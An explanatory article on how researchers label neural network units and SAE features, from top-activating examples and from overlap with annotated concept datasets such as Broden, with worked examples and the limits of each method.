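# Labeling neural network units from their top-activating examples and from concept datasets

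## What it means to label a unit

Labeling a unit of a neural network means attaching a short human description, such as "detects lamps" or "tracks legal text", to one small part of the network, such as a neuron. A trained network is a long series of arithmetic operations, and its intermediate values have no labels. Researchers label them in two main ways. They look at the inputs that produce a unit's largest outputs and write down what those inputs have in common, or they take a dataset in which people have marked where each concept occurs and measure how well the unit's output matches the marks. Physiologists had already described single brain cells by the stimuli that excited them, and the debate over what such descriptions are worth carried over from neuroscience along with the practice.

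### Units and activations

A *unit* is the part of a network that is given a label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word for any scalar function of the network's input. Such a function takes an input, such as a picture or a text, and returns one number, called the unit's *activation*. The simplest unit is a single neuron. A *direction*, which is a weighted sum of the neurons in a layer, is also a unit. A component that outputs a list of numbers, such as an attention head in a language model, is not a unit.

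In image networks, many units give a separate number for each place in the picture. A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes one number at each stop. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes the layout of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that many labeling studies have used. Its first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, and each moves four pixels at a time. The numbers from one filter form a grid, the activation map, which shows where in the picture the filter's pattern appeared and how strongly. Researchers call a filter together with its map a *channel*, and when they want a single number for the whole picture, they take the map's maximum or average. Neurons in AlexNet's last layers, which are fully connected, have no map and give only one number per picture.

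A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and the layers that contain the neurons process each list separately, so a neuron has one activation per token. Attention layers have already mixed information from earlier tokens into the list, so the same word can produce a high activation in one sentence and none in another.

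Researchers cannot check a unit on every possible input, so they label it from its activations on a sample of inputs, called the *probe dataset*. The sample may be the network's training data or a collection built for the purpose. A concept that never occurs in the sample will not appear in the label.

### What a label claims

Suppose somebody runs 10,000 photographs, 600 of which include a dog, through an image classifier and looks at the 20 that most strongly activate one neuron in a late layer. All 20 show dogs, so the person labels the neuron "dog". The label fits the neuron's strongest responses, which is the weakest claim a person can make by labeling a unit. "Animal" fits the same 20 photographs, and so does "shaggy fur" if the dogs are all long-haired.

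It is a stronger claim that the label predicts when the unit is active and when it is not. Checking it takes the other 9,980 photographs. Say the neuron is active (above some level that the researcher has to choose) on 1,000 photographs in all, and only 250 of those contain a dog. The rest show sheep, bears and shag carpets. Then P(dog | active), the share of activating photographs that contain a dog, is 25%. P(active | dog), the share of dog photographs that activate the neuron, is 250 out of 600, or about 42%, because short-haired and distant dogs leave it silent. The neuron does have something to do with dogs, since 25% is about four times their share of the whole collection. But anyone who used the label to predict its activity would be wrong about most of the photographs that activate it and would also expect activity on 350 dogs that produce none. (Different papers attach the words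 "precision" and "recall" to these two shares in opposite ways, so it is safer to write them out.)

The strongest claim is that the label describes what the unit contributes to the network's output. Testing this requires intervening on the network, because observing activations isn't enough. One method is *ablation*, in which the researcher sets the neuron's activation to zero and runs the photographs again. Suppose the network still recognizes dogs exactly as before, because other neurons carry the same information, but starts to mistake sheep for goats. Then "dog" is the wrong label for what the neuron contributes, regardless of what the top 20 photographs show.

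A label can also correctly predict when a unit is active even though the unit has no effect on the network's output. For example, a neuron could be active on every dog and on nothing else, but have outgoing weights so close to zero that it doesn't affect later layers. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction between concepts that a network encodes and concepts that it uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scale, grading claims about a network's features on six levels. The highest level requires an account that correctly predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. The paper also warns that the levels do not necessarily imply one another. Likewise, a unit can push the output toward "dog" and still be active on many other things.

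Most published labels describe the inputs that activate a unit. Oikarinen and colleagues define the goal of such a label as a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation. A label in this sense should predict the unit's activation from the input, but it doesn't describe the unit's effect on the network's output. However, the evidence presented is often a row of top-activating images, and a phrase like "dog detector" suggests that the unit also has a role inside the network. Much of the criticism of unit labels concerns this gap between what a label suggests and what the evidence supports.

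### Polysemantic units and sparse autoencoders

Unlike the dog neuron, many units seem to have several themes. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) show a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether cats and cars share some subtle property, they computed images that excite the neuron. They got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which have nothing in common. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Units like these are called *polysemantic*, and an accurate label for one has to be a list rather than a single word. Polysemantic units also make connections harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings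 feeds another with five, the single connection between them has to be thought about as 25.

Some units may look polysemantic only because the researcher lacks the concept they track. A commenter on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a 2024 forum post, imagines a researcher ignorant of thermodynamics who studies a unit that tracks entropy. Its activation rises when things get warmer and also when two gases mix, so the researcher concludes that it has no single meaning. In other cases the polysemanticity is real, and training favors it because it lowers the loss. Bricken and colleagues work through a toy network with one on-off neuron and four equally likely inputs, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the network gets A right and splits its prediction evenly among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about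 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69.

The most popular explanation for polysemantic units is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than a layer has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This works as long as few concepts are present at once. Superposition cannot explain every case, since the toy neuron above is polysemantic without it, and Shi and colleagues note that rotating two perfectly separate directions away from the neuron axes is enough to make every neuron respond to both concepts. If superposition is common, it is often right to label directions instead of neurons, but nobody knows in advance where the directions point. Bricken and colleagues, and independently Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) in *Sparse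 Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders to look for them.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that takes the list of activations $\mathbf{x}$ from one layer and rebuilds it as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

where each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how much of it is present (zero or more), and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training minimizes the squared error of the rebuilt list plus a penalty on the sum of the $f_i$, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. The dictionary of directions is usually much larger than the layer. Bricken and colleagues mainly studied 4,096 directions for a layer of 512 neurons, and went up to 131,072. One entry in the dictionary is an *SAE feature*, and $f_i$ is its activation. It gives one number per token, as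 a neuron does, and it comes without a name, so researchers label it in the same way.

One of those features shows how to test all three claims on a real unit. Bricken and colleagues labeled it "Arabic script". Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% at high activations. However, the feature does not activate on some Arabic tokens, including several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different feature activates instead. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. This test is needed because SAE training uses only the layer's activations and could in principle pick up patterns in the data that the network never uses. The evidence therefore supports all three claims, though imperfectly. This is also a favorable case, since the researchers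 say they chose the feature because a computer can easily check which tokens are Arabic. No such check is available for a feature about fantasy games, which they give as a contrasting example.

### From grandmother cells to SAE features

By the 1960s, recordings from single brain cells had shown that some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges and other simple stimuli. By extrapolation, there might also be a cell for every familiar object. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the name "grandmother cell" to a joke that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT in 1969, in which a surgeon removes, cell by cell, a patient's memory of his mother and then moves on to grandmothers. The Polish physiologist Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed something similar, which he called gnostic units. According to Barwich, the idea of grandmother cells faded without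 being disproved, partly because nobody had settled whether such a cell should respond to one's own grandmother or to any grandmother, and whether it should respond to her voice as well as her face. Roy (2020), in a commentary also titled *The Value of Failure in Science*, disputes that the idea failed.

Later recordings from epilepsy patients produced the best-known unit label in neuroscience, the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", which responded to various pictures of the actress. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that it did not respond when she stood next to Brad Pitt, but did respond to her co-star Lisa Kudrow without Aniston in the picture. This work also shows the limits of the probe dataset. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 cells that each responded to exactly one picture, 86 of which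 also responded to the written name of what the picture showed. The paper adds that any cell with no response might also have qualified if the patient had been shown the right thing.

With artificial networks, researchers can run far more inputs, and they can also compute an input that strongly activates a chosen unit. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal did this in 2009 with *activation maximization*, which adjusts an image step by step to raise a unit's activation. The simplest version produces noise that people cannot interpret, so later versions added a second network to keep the images natural. Work on image classifiers between 2013 and 2015 relied more on real photographs. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that single neurons looked no more interpretable than random directions. In 2015, Bolei Zhou and colleagues asked people to name what the 60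 images that activated a unit most strongly had in common, and reported many "object detectors", including one for lamps. In 2017, *network dissection* replaced the human namers with a measurement of how much a unit's activation maps overlap with pixel-by-pixel image annotations.

By 2020 the disagreement was open. Olah and colleagues, who report spending thousands of hours studying neurons, held that the typical neuron is understandable. Gale and colleagues measured units that earlier work had called object detectors and found that they missed many instances of the object, fired on many other things, or both. *An extension of the localist representation theory* (Roy, 2013) lists one of Gale's colleagues, Jeffrey Bowers, among the defenders of grandmother cells in the brain, so the result is unlikely to come from a dislike of selective cells. The two groups were partly arguing about different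 evidence. For curve detectors, their best case, Olah and colleagues used much more than top images. They also drew synthetic curves, rotated them, and read the weights. Gale and colleagues asked whether a unit picks out a whole class of objects, such as lamps, and hit rates and false alarms are the right measure for that question.

Researchers next labeled units in language models. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write labels for some 307,000 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. The label accounted for more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of them, under 2%. Since then, much of the attention has shifted to SAE features, which researchers label too.

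### What people use labels for

Researchers can use labels to compare models. Bricken and colleagues trained a second copy of their language model from a different random start and found a feature whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of their Arabic feature, which suggests that both copies had learned the same thing. Labels also help with auditing, because a person can search a model for units related to, say, deception or ethnicity and watch when they become active. Finally, researchers use labels to explain whole computations, where one wrong label makes the explanation wrong. Keller and Eisenmann describe work on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which researchers labeled and grouped features by hand, and could then follow the model from "Dallas" to Texas to Austin when it had to name a state capital.

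Editing is the most demanding use of a label, because changing how a model handles a concept requires finding units that affect its output. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels for this purpose by picking neurons by their labels, swapping in activations from a different input, and checking whether the model's answer changed accordingly. On most tasks, choosing neurons by label worked about as well as choosing them at random.

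## Labels from the top-activating examples

Most programs that label units in language models still work from top-activating examples, as researchers did with image classifiers by 2013, except that another language model now does the looking. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the probe dataset through the network and record the unit's activation on every input. If an input has several activations, reduce them to one number.
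2. Sort the inputs by this number and keep the top *k*.
3. Mark the part of each input that goes with the high activation, by cropping the image or highlighting the token.
4. Ask a person or a model what the marked parts have in common. The answer is the label.

Published values of *k* mostly lie between 5 and 100, out of probe datasets with tens of thousands of inputs or more.

### Zhou's object detectors

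*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), which appeared at a conference in 2015, made "object detectors" a common phrase. It compares two networks with nearly the same design as AlexNet. One was trained to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. The other was trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, without any labels for the objects in them. Zhou and colleagues wanted to know whether the scene network had developed units that detect objects anyway.

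Their probe dataset had about 200,000 images, roughly half of objects and half of scenes. To find which part of an image activated a unit, they covered a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, measured how much the activation changed, and repeated this all over the image. This took about 5,000 altered copies of each image. They averaged the results over a unit's top images to estimate the typical size of the region that affects it. In the last convolutional stage, this region was about 72 pixels across, much less than the 195 pixels that could in theory affect the unit. They then cut out of each top image the region where the unit was active.

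Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw the top 60 cut-outs for a unit. They described a common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and put the theme into one of six groups, from simple colors to whole scenes. The set also included three images that the unit responded to very negatively, which workers had to reject before they could submit. The share of top images that fit the theme was the unit's "precision". Zhou and colleagues analyzed the themes only for units above 75%, which was around 60% of the units in each layer. Gale and colleagues describe this cutoff as the definition of an object detector. They give a precision of 0.84 for the lamp unit that became the standard illustration, meaning that about 50 of its 60 top images showed lamps.

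This covers only the top 60 of 200,000 images, or 0.03%. As with the dog neuron, it does not show how the unit behaves on the rest. The raters also chose the theme after seeing the same 60 images they then judged it on, and a rater who types "furniture" instead of "chair" will have fewer images to reject.

Still, the labels captured something real about the scene network. Its last convolutional stage had 256 units, including 15 for buildings, nine for people and six for different types of lamp. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it occurs in photographs (0.54). Meaningless labels would not produce this pattern. Zhou and colleagues also tested the units on photographs in which people had outlined the objects, and report that many units located the objects very well. However, 115 of the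 256 units did not detect objects at all.

### Replacing the raters

Paying people to look at every unit is slow. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, paid them once and trained a model on their answers. For about 20,000 units in seven networks, they took the top 15 images and marked the regions where the activation exceeded its 99th percentile. Three people described what each set had in common. The resulting program, MILAN, picks the description $d$ with the highest value of

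$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d),$$

where $E$ is the unit's set of top images, $p(d \mid E)$ is the estimated probability that a person would describe that set with $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that they would use $d$ for any unit at all. The second term penalizes descriptions that fit everything, and $\lambda$, which MILAN sets to 0.2, controls how much. Free descriptions can be more specific than a fixed list of concepts. One neuron, for example, was active on patches of grass near animals but not on grass alone.

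MILAN's descriptions of neurons in networks it had not seen in training were closer to human descriptions than the labels from network dissection, which picks from a fixed list. MILAN also made mistakes, such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes. But the people had seen the same 15 top images, so agreement with them tests the captioning but not the decision to look only at those images. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the images do not completely characterize a neuron, and call the comparison a sanity check. Their better argument is that the labels were useful, since deleting neurons that responded to written text made an image classifier more robust to misleading text in pictures.

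Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, used no human descriptions. They used CLIP, a model that had learned from captioned images to estimate how well any text fits any image. Their method computes the fit between every probe image and each of 20,000 common English words, and picks the word that best fits the unit's top images, using almost the same formula as MILAN. The standard version uses the top 100 images and gives slightly more weight to those with the highest activations, while a simpler version uses 28. They also tried using cosine similarity to compare words with activations across the whole probe dataset, but this worked poorly, probably because it gave too much weight to images that hardly activate the unit.

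Oikarinen and Weng could check their labels on neurons in a network's final layer, because each of these is trained to recognize one known class. In a network that classifies scenes, CLIP-Dissect found the exact class name for 58% of the output neurons tested, against 44% for network dissection with the same list of concepts. Hidden neurons have no known correct labels, so the researchers judged the descriptions of 500 randomly chosen ones and found about 65% to be a good match. Typical errors were "zebra" for a neuron that probably detects stripes and "underwater" for one that probably detects blue.

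They also compared the labels with images further down the list. The labels matched images from the top 0.1% of activations quite well, but images from the top 1% and 5% were often only slightly related to the label. Color labels fit better than object labels. They point out that some of this is unavoidable because the probe dataset has few images of each object. ImageNet's validation set, for example, has 50 images of each class among 50,000. Images of one class can fill the top 0.1%, but even a perfect detector for that class would have other images in its top 1%.

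### GPT-4 labels GPT-2

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied the same idea to all 307,200 neurons in the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), who reworked the method in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the steps. The researchers ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens from the model's training data through it, and for each neuron kept the five excerpts containing the highest activations. Then came three stages:

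- **Explain.** GPT-4 received the five excerpts as a list of tokens, each with the neuron's activation next to it, and wrote a short description.
- **Simulate.** GPT-4 received only the description and predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other excerpts.
- **Score.** The score was the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The simulation made it possible to rank labels without asking people, which was new at this scale. The headline scores used a mix of top-activating and random excerpts, and this mix has its own problems.

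In its summary of the work, published under the same title, OpenAI wrote that the vast majority of labels scored poorly. It reported "over 1,000" neurons with a score of at least 0.8, which means that, according to GPT-4, the label accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". Most of these well-explained neurons, it added, were not very interesting. Huang and colleagues count about 1,700 neurons with such scores in the published data, or about 0.6% of the total. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 label randomly chosen neurons with the original prompt, used a GPT-3.5 model for the simulation, and found an average score of 0.12. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to 64% of the variation in activation, and one of 0.12 to just over 1%.

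A low score can mean that the label is bad or that the neuron has no short description. Some evidence supports each explanation. OpenAI found that people still wrote better labels than GPT-4, and that GPT-4's labels improved when it generated possible counterexamples and revised its label using the neuron's responses to them. Lee and colleagues simplified the prompt, showing GPT-3.5 the plain text followed by a list of the strongly activating tokens. This raised GPT-3.5's average score on random neurons from 0.10 to 0.12 but made no difference for GPT-4.

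The evidence that neurons are part of the problem is stronger. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes an experiment in which Bills and colleagues searched for directions that were easy to label. They alternated between labeling a direction and adjusting it to fit its label better. In layer 10, the average score was 0.147 for neurons and 0.718 for the directions. The second number is inflated because the search optimized the score, but GPT-4 could clearly write high-scoring labels for some units.

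### From neurons to SAE features

The same method works on SAE features without modification, and researchers often call it MaxAct, for maximum activation. In a recent version on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their labels, the labeling model receives the tokens with the highest activations, the texts around them, and the output words that the feature makes more likely. It is told to look for patterns and write a specific label of 3 to 20 words. For one feature on the site, the three kinds of evidence were consistent: the top tokens were pieces of Welsh and Gaelic words, the texts were about Celtic languages, and the promoted words included "Ireland". Other labels are harder to use, such as one for a feature from a small GPT-2 model that starts "words and symbols often linked with specifying details or making lists". The page shows no score for that label.

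One of the main changes since 2023 is that the labeler also sees the output words a feature promotes. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that publishes an open-source labeling program, included them because they give information about a feature's effect as well as its inputs. Another change is in which examples the labeler sees. An SAE feature is typically active in fewer than one in 10,000 contexts, so a random sample of text would contain almost no examples that activate it. The examples therefore have to be selected, but they don't have to be the ones that activate the feature most.

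*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of choosing the excerpts used to label a feature. The paper's program, also from EleutherAI, collects activations over 10 million tokens and shows a Llama model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature, at a cost of about $200 per million features. Labels based only on the top excerpts were concise and accurate for those excerpts but missed much of what activated the feature. Excerpts drawn at random from all the active ones gave labels that covered more but sometimes described the top examples less well. Taking equal numbers from each tenth of the activation range could produce labels too broad to mean anything.

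Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, note that most earlier programs use the most strongly activating examples. They argue that this makes sense for neurons, whose weaker activations are noisy, but not for features that training has pushed toward a single meaning. Their program draws 100 examples from 20 levels of activation, with extra weight on the rare strong ones. It also traces which earlier tokens contributed to each activation and hides the rest. The token with the high activation is often not the one that caused it, and labelers who have to guess the cause from the full text tend to write vague labels.

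### Can people predict a unit from its top images?

The best evidence for top-activating examples comes from experiments in which people predicted a unit's response instead of describing it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, set out to test synthetic images made by activation maximization and included real photographs only as a baseline. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly.

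In the first experiment, with ten participants, people were right 92% of the time after seeing real photographs and 82% after seeing synthetic images. Without examples, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were also faster and more confident with real photographs. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, people were right 73% of the time after seeing a single strongly activating photograph and 64% after seeing a single synthetic image. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Participants did only slightly better on channels selected for being easy to interpret than on random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the result does not depend on selecting such channels.

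However, the two photographs in each question came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range. If the channel responds mainly to dogs, participants have to tell a dog from something that barely activates the channel, but not from a sheep that activates it half as much. Borowski and colleagues designed the task to measure the best possible performance, and warn that accuracy may be lower with less extreme images. Participants also did not have to name what the images shared. The researchers were often surprised that participants chose correctly, because they themselves could not see what made the answer right. The 92% accuracy is therefore better evidence for showing people the images than for replacing the images with a label.

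Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues asked a harder question in their next study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a gray or colored square covering a different part. One square was placed where it reduced the unit's activation most, and the other where it reduced it least. The 323 participants, recruited online, had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more.

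| Images shown beforehand | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine real photographs | 67% |
| Nine synthetic images | 67% |
| Five real, four synthetic | 67% |
| Real photographs, blurred except for the key region | 66% |

A person who always chose the copy in which the main object was still visible would have scored 63% without looking at any examples. Two of the researchers took the test and scored 73% with real photographs and 62% with none. Top images therefore helped people a little in working out which part of a picture mattered, but much less than they helped in working out which pictures mattered. This makes sense because a dog's eyes and face nearly always appear together, so nine photographs of dogs do not reveal whether the unit needs the eyes or the face. The questions also varied in difficulty. The two squares had similar effects in some pairs, and accuracy tended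 to be higher where their effects differed more.

### Why the top examples look alike

A set of top examples usually looks coherent, partly because of how it was chosen. Similar inputs tend to produce similar activations. If the photograph with the highest activation shows a spaniel on a lawn, other photographs of spaniels on lawns will probably rank just below it, and if *k* is small, they may fill the whole set.

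The highest activations also tend to come from inputs that contain everything the unit responds to. If a unit's activation is the sum of 3 for fur, 2 for grass and 2 for a collar, a lawn scores 2, a cat on a sofa 3, a sheep in a meadow 5, and a dog with a collar on a lawn 7. If the probe dataset has 100 photographs of dogs with collars on lawns, they will fill the top 60. The label "dog on a lawn" fits all 60, although the unit is active on every lawn and every furry animal in the dataset. The top examples can also leave out a second theme. If a unit reaches 10 on dogs but only 8 on cars, and at least 60 dogs score above 8, the top 60 will include no cars to suggest that the label is incomplete.

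The labeler's instructions add to the effect because they call for a common theme. CLIP-Dissect returns its best-fitting word for any unit unless the user sets a minimum score. It labeled one first-layer neuron "music", though neither MILAN nor human annotators could find a clear concept for that neuron. A language model can always produce a more abstract label. In one case on Neuronpedia, the labeling model described a unit's top texts as "diverse". They included medical research, a question about a zip archive, a report on sport shooting and somebody's name. The model still wrote that "the common thread seems to be identifying specific introductory tokens or abbreviations".

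## Labels from overlap with annotated concepts

A person who labels a unit from its top examples chooses the theme after seeing them, and never sees the images that contain the theme but do not activate the unit. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) addressed both problems by fixing the list of possible labels in advance and using images in which people had already marked where each concept occurs. A unit that does not respond to most of the lamps in these images gets a lower score for "lamp". But someone has to annotate every concept that might become a label.

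### The Broden dataset

Bau and colleagues merged five existing image collections into one, which they called Broden, for "broadly and densely labeled". It covers 1,197 concepts in six categories:

| Category | Concepts | Average number of images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 468 | 38 |
| Objects | 584 | 491 |
| Parts | 234 | 854 |
| Materials | 32 | 1,703 |
| Textures | 47 | 140 |
| Colors | 11 | 59,250 |

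(The categories add up to 1,376, presumably because some words belong to more than one.)

Most annotations are pixel-accurate outlines. Scene and texture labels apply to the whole picture, so the mask for "kitchen" covers everything in a photograph of a kitchen. A program gave every pixel one of 11 color names. Several concepts can apply to one pixel. For example, a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored distinctions such as left and right, and dropped concepts with fewer than ten images.

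### How network dissection works

The method treats each convolutional unit as if somebody had built it to outline one concept, and checks which concept it outlines best:

1. Run every image $\mathbf{x}$ in Broden through the network and save the activation map $A_k(\mathbf{x})$ of unit $k$.
2. Find the unit's activation threshold $T_k$, the level it exceeds at 0.5% of all map positions in the dataset, so that $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$.
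3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotations. Maps in late layers are coarse, so the program fills in the missing values by interpolating between neighboring ones.
4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. They form a binary mask, $M_k(\mathbf{x})$.
5. Compare this mask with the annotated mask $L_c(\mathbf{x})$ of every concept $c$, using intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cap L_c(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cup L_c(\mathbf{x})|}$$

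6. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU. If this IoU is above 0.04, call the unit a detector of the concept.

The bars in the formula denote pixel counts, and the numerator and denominator are each summed over the whole dataset before dividing. An image full of lamps on which the unit doesn't activate therefore adds nothing to the numerator and a lot to the denominator. The sums exclude images with no annotations in the concept's category, because activation on an unlabeled lamp would otherwise count as an error.

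Bau and colleagues summarize a layer by its number of *unique detectors*, which is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector in the layer, so ten lamp detectors add only one to the count.

Suppose a unit's mask covers 5,000 pixels, lamps cover 20,000, and the two share 2,000. Together they cover 5,000 + 20,000 − 2,000 = 23,000 pixels, so the IoU is 2,000/23,000, or about 0.087, which is more than twice the cutoff. If no other concept scores higher, the unit counts as a lamp detector, although 60% of its mask lies on other things and the mask covers only 10% of the lamp pixels.

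IoU combines the same two shares as in the dog example, now measured in pixels:

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{IoU}} = \frac{1}{P(\text{concept} \mid \text{active})} + \frac{1}{P(\text{active} \mid \text{concept})} - 1$$

For the lamp unit this gives 1/0.4 + 1/0.1 − 1 = 11.5, and 1/11.5 is again 0.087. Units that make very different errors can have the same IoU. A unit whose mask lies entirely on lamps but covers only 8.7% of the lamp area has an IoU of 0.087, and so does a unit whose mask covers every lamp but has only 8.7% of its area on lamps.

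As with the dog neuron, the connection can still be real. If lamps take up 1% of all pixels, a mask placed at random would have about 1% of its area on lamps, not 40%. But the word "detector" is misleading because it suggests an IoU much closer to 1.

### Which networks have more detectors

In AlexNet, most labels in the first two convolutional layers were colors and textures, while objects and parts became more common toward the fifth and last, conv5. In a longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of five network designs. ResNet had the largest number of unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Deeper networks generally did better, but, as the researchers acknowledge, the count favors networks with more units. Relative to the number of units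 in the layer, VGG came first.

The training task also mattered. Networks trained to recognize scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained to recognize objects, in line with the earlier work on object detectors. Networks trained without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to color in gray photographs had almost no color detectors, which makes sense because its input had no color. Learning to write captions produced many object detectors. These differences would be hard to explain if the labels were noise.

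A network can perform better with fewer detectors. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, AlexNet's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell considerably. Randomly rotating the directions in the conv5 layer removed 80% of its unique detectors without removing any information. Widening the layer from 256 to 768 units added many unique detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few more.

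Zhou, Bau and colleagues also tracked single units while retraining an object-recognition network to recognize scenes. Of its 256 conv5 units, 139 kept their labels. One unit's label changed from white dogs to waterfalls, with "white" and "crystalline" in between. The old and new concepts often shared a color or texture. A unit like this may have responded to something white and fluffy all along, while its label changed to whichever concept overlapped most with its activations.

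### Do people agree with the labels?

To validate the labels, the researchers used the human descriptions from the earlier study of object detectors. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk first checked these descriptions against the images, and the researchers kept only the units whose description passed. Other raters then saw 15 images with a unit's most strongly activating patches highlighted and said whether a given phrase described most of the patches. The phrase came from either a person or network dissection, and the raters did not know which.

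| Layer of AlexNet | Units included | Human labels judged descriptive | Network dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

At conv5, the method did best on units for scenes, where raters accepted 86% of its labels and 81% of the human ones. It did worst on textures, where they accepted 39% of its labels and 96% of the human ones. Bau and colleagues attribute the low figure at conv1 to Broden having too few colors and textures to describe what most of those units respond to. In some disagreements, both labels fit. For one conv4 unit, the method chose "chequered" and people chose "windows", and both words describe a grid of window panes.

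The 71% is a share of the 194 units that people could describe, not of all 256. More importantly, the raters saw only the 15 strongest patches, so the test shows whether a label fits the top examples. The lamp unit with 60% of its mask outside the lamps would pass if its 15 strongest patches all showed lamps. IoU uses more of the data, so it can detect such cases. In an example from Zhou, Bau and colleagues, the top patches for a weighted sum of units consistently look like heads, but across the dataset the sum overlapped with heads less than the best single unit did.

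### Formulas in place of single words

A network dissection label names one concept, so it cannot describe a unit that responds to both cats and cars. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the masks and the IoU but allowed labels that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are far too many formulas to try them all, so they used beam search, which extends each of the ten best formulas by one concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this up to a maximum length.

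Across the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, the method's labels had an average IoU of 0.059 with one concept, which is equivalent to network dissection, and 0.099 with up to ten. Longer labels sometimes completely changed the interpretation of a unit. Network dissection labeled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, which rose to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The longest formula included volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and others, but excluded football fields. The unit seems to respond to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the single concept that overlapped with it most.

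Mu and Andreas read the ten-concept formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 69% described a meaningful combination, while 31% included unrelated concepts. A formula can also point to a concept missing from the dataset. For example, the objects in "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" all have vertical rails, which nobody had annotated in Broden.

Part of the improvement in IoU is guaranteed, though. A search that may use up to ten concepts can still return the best single concept, so raising the limit cannot lower the score. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) point out in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* that the best possible IoU would approach 1 if there were no limit on explanation length. The rise from 0.059 to 0.099 therefore reflects both better descriptions and a closer fit to the particular images in the dataset, and we can't tell from the average alone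 how much each contributes.

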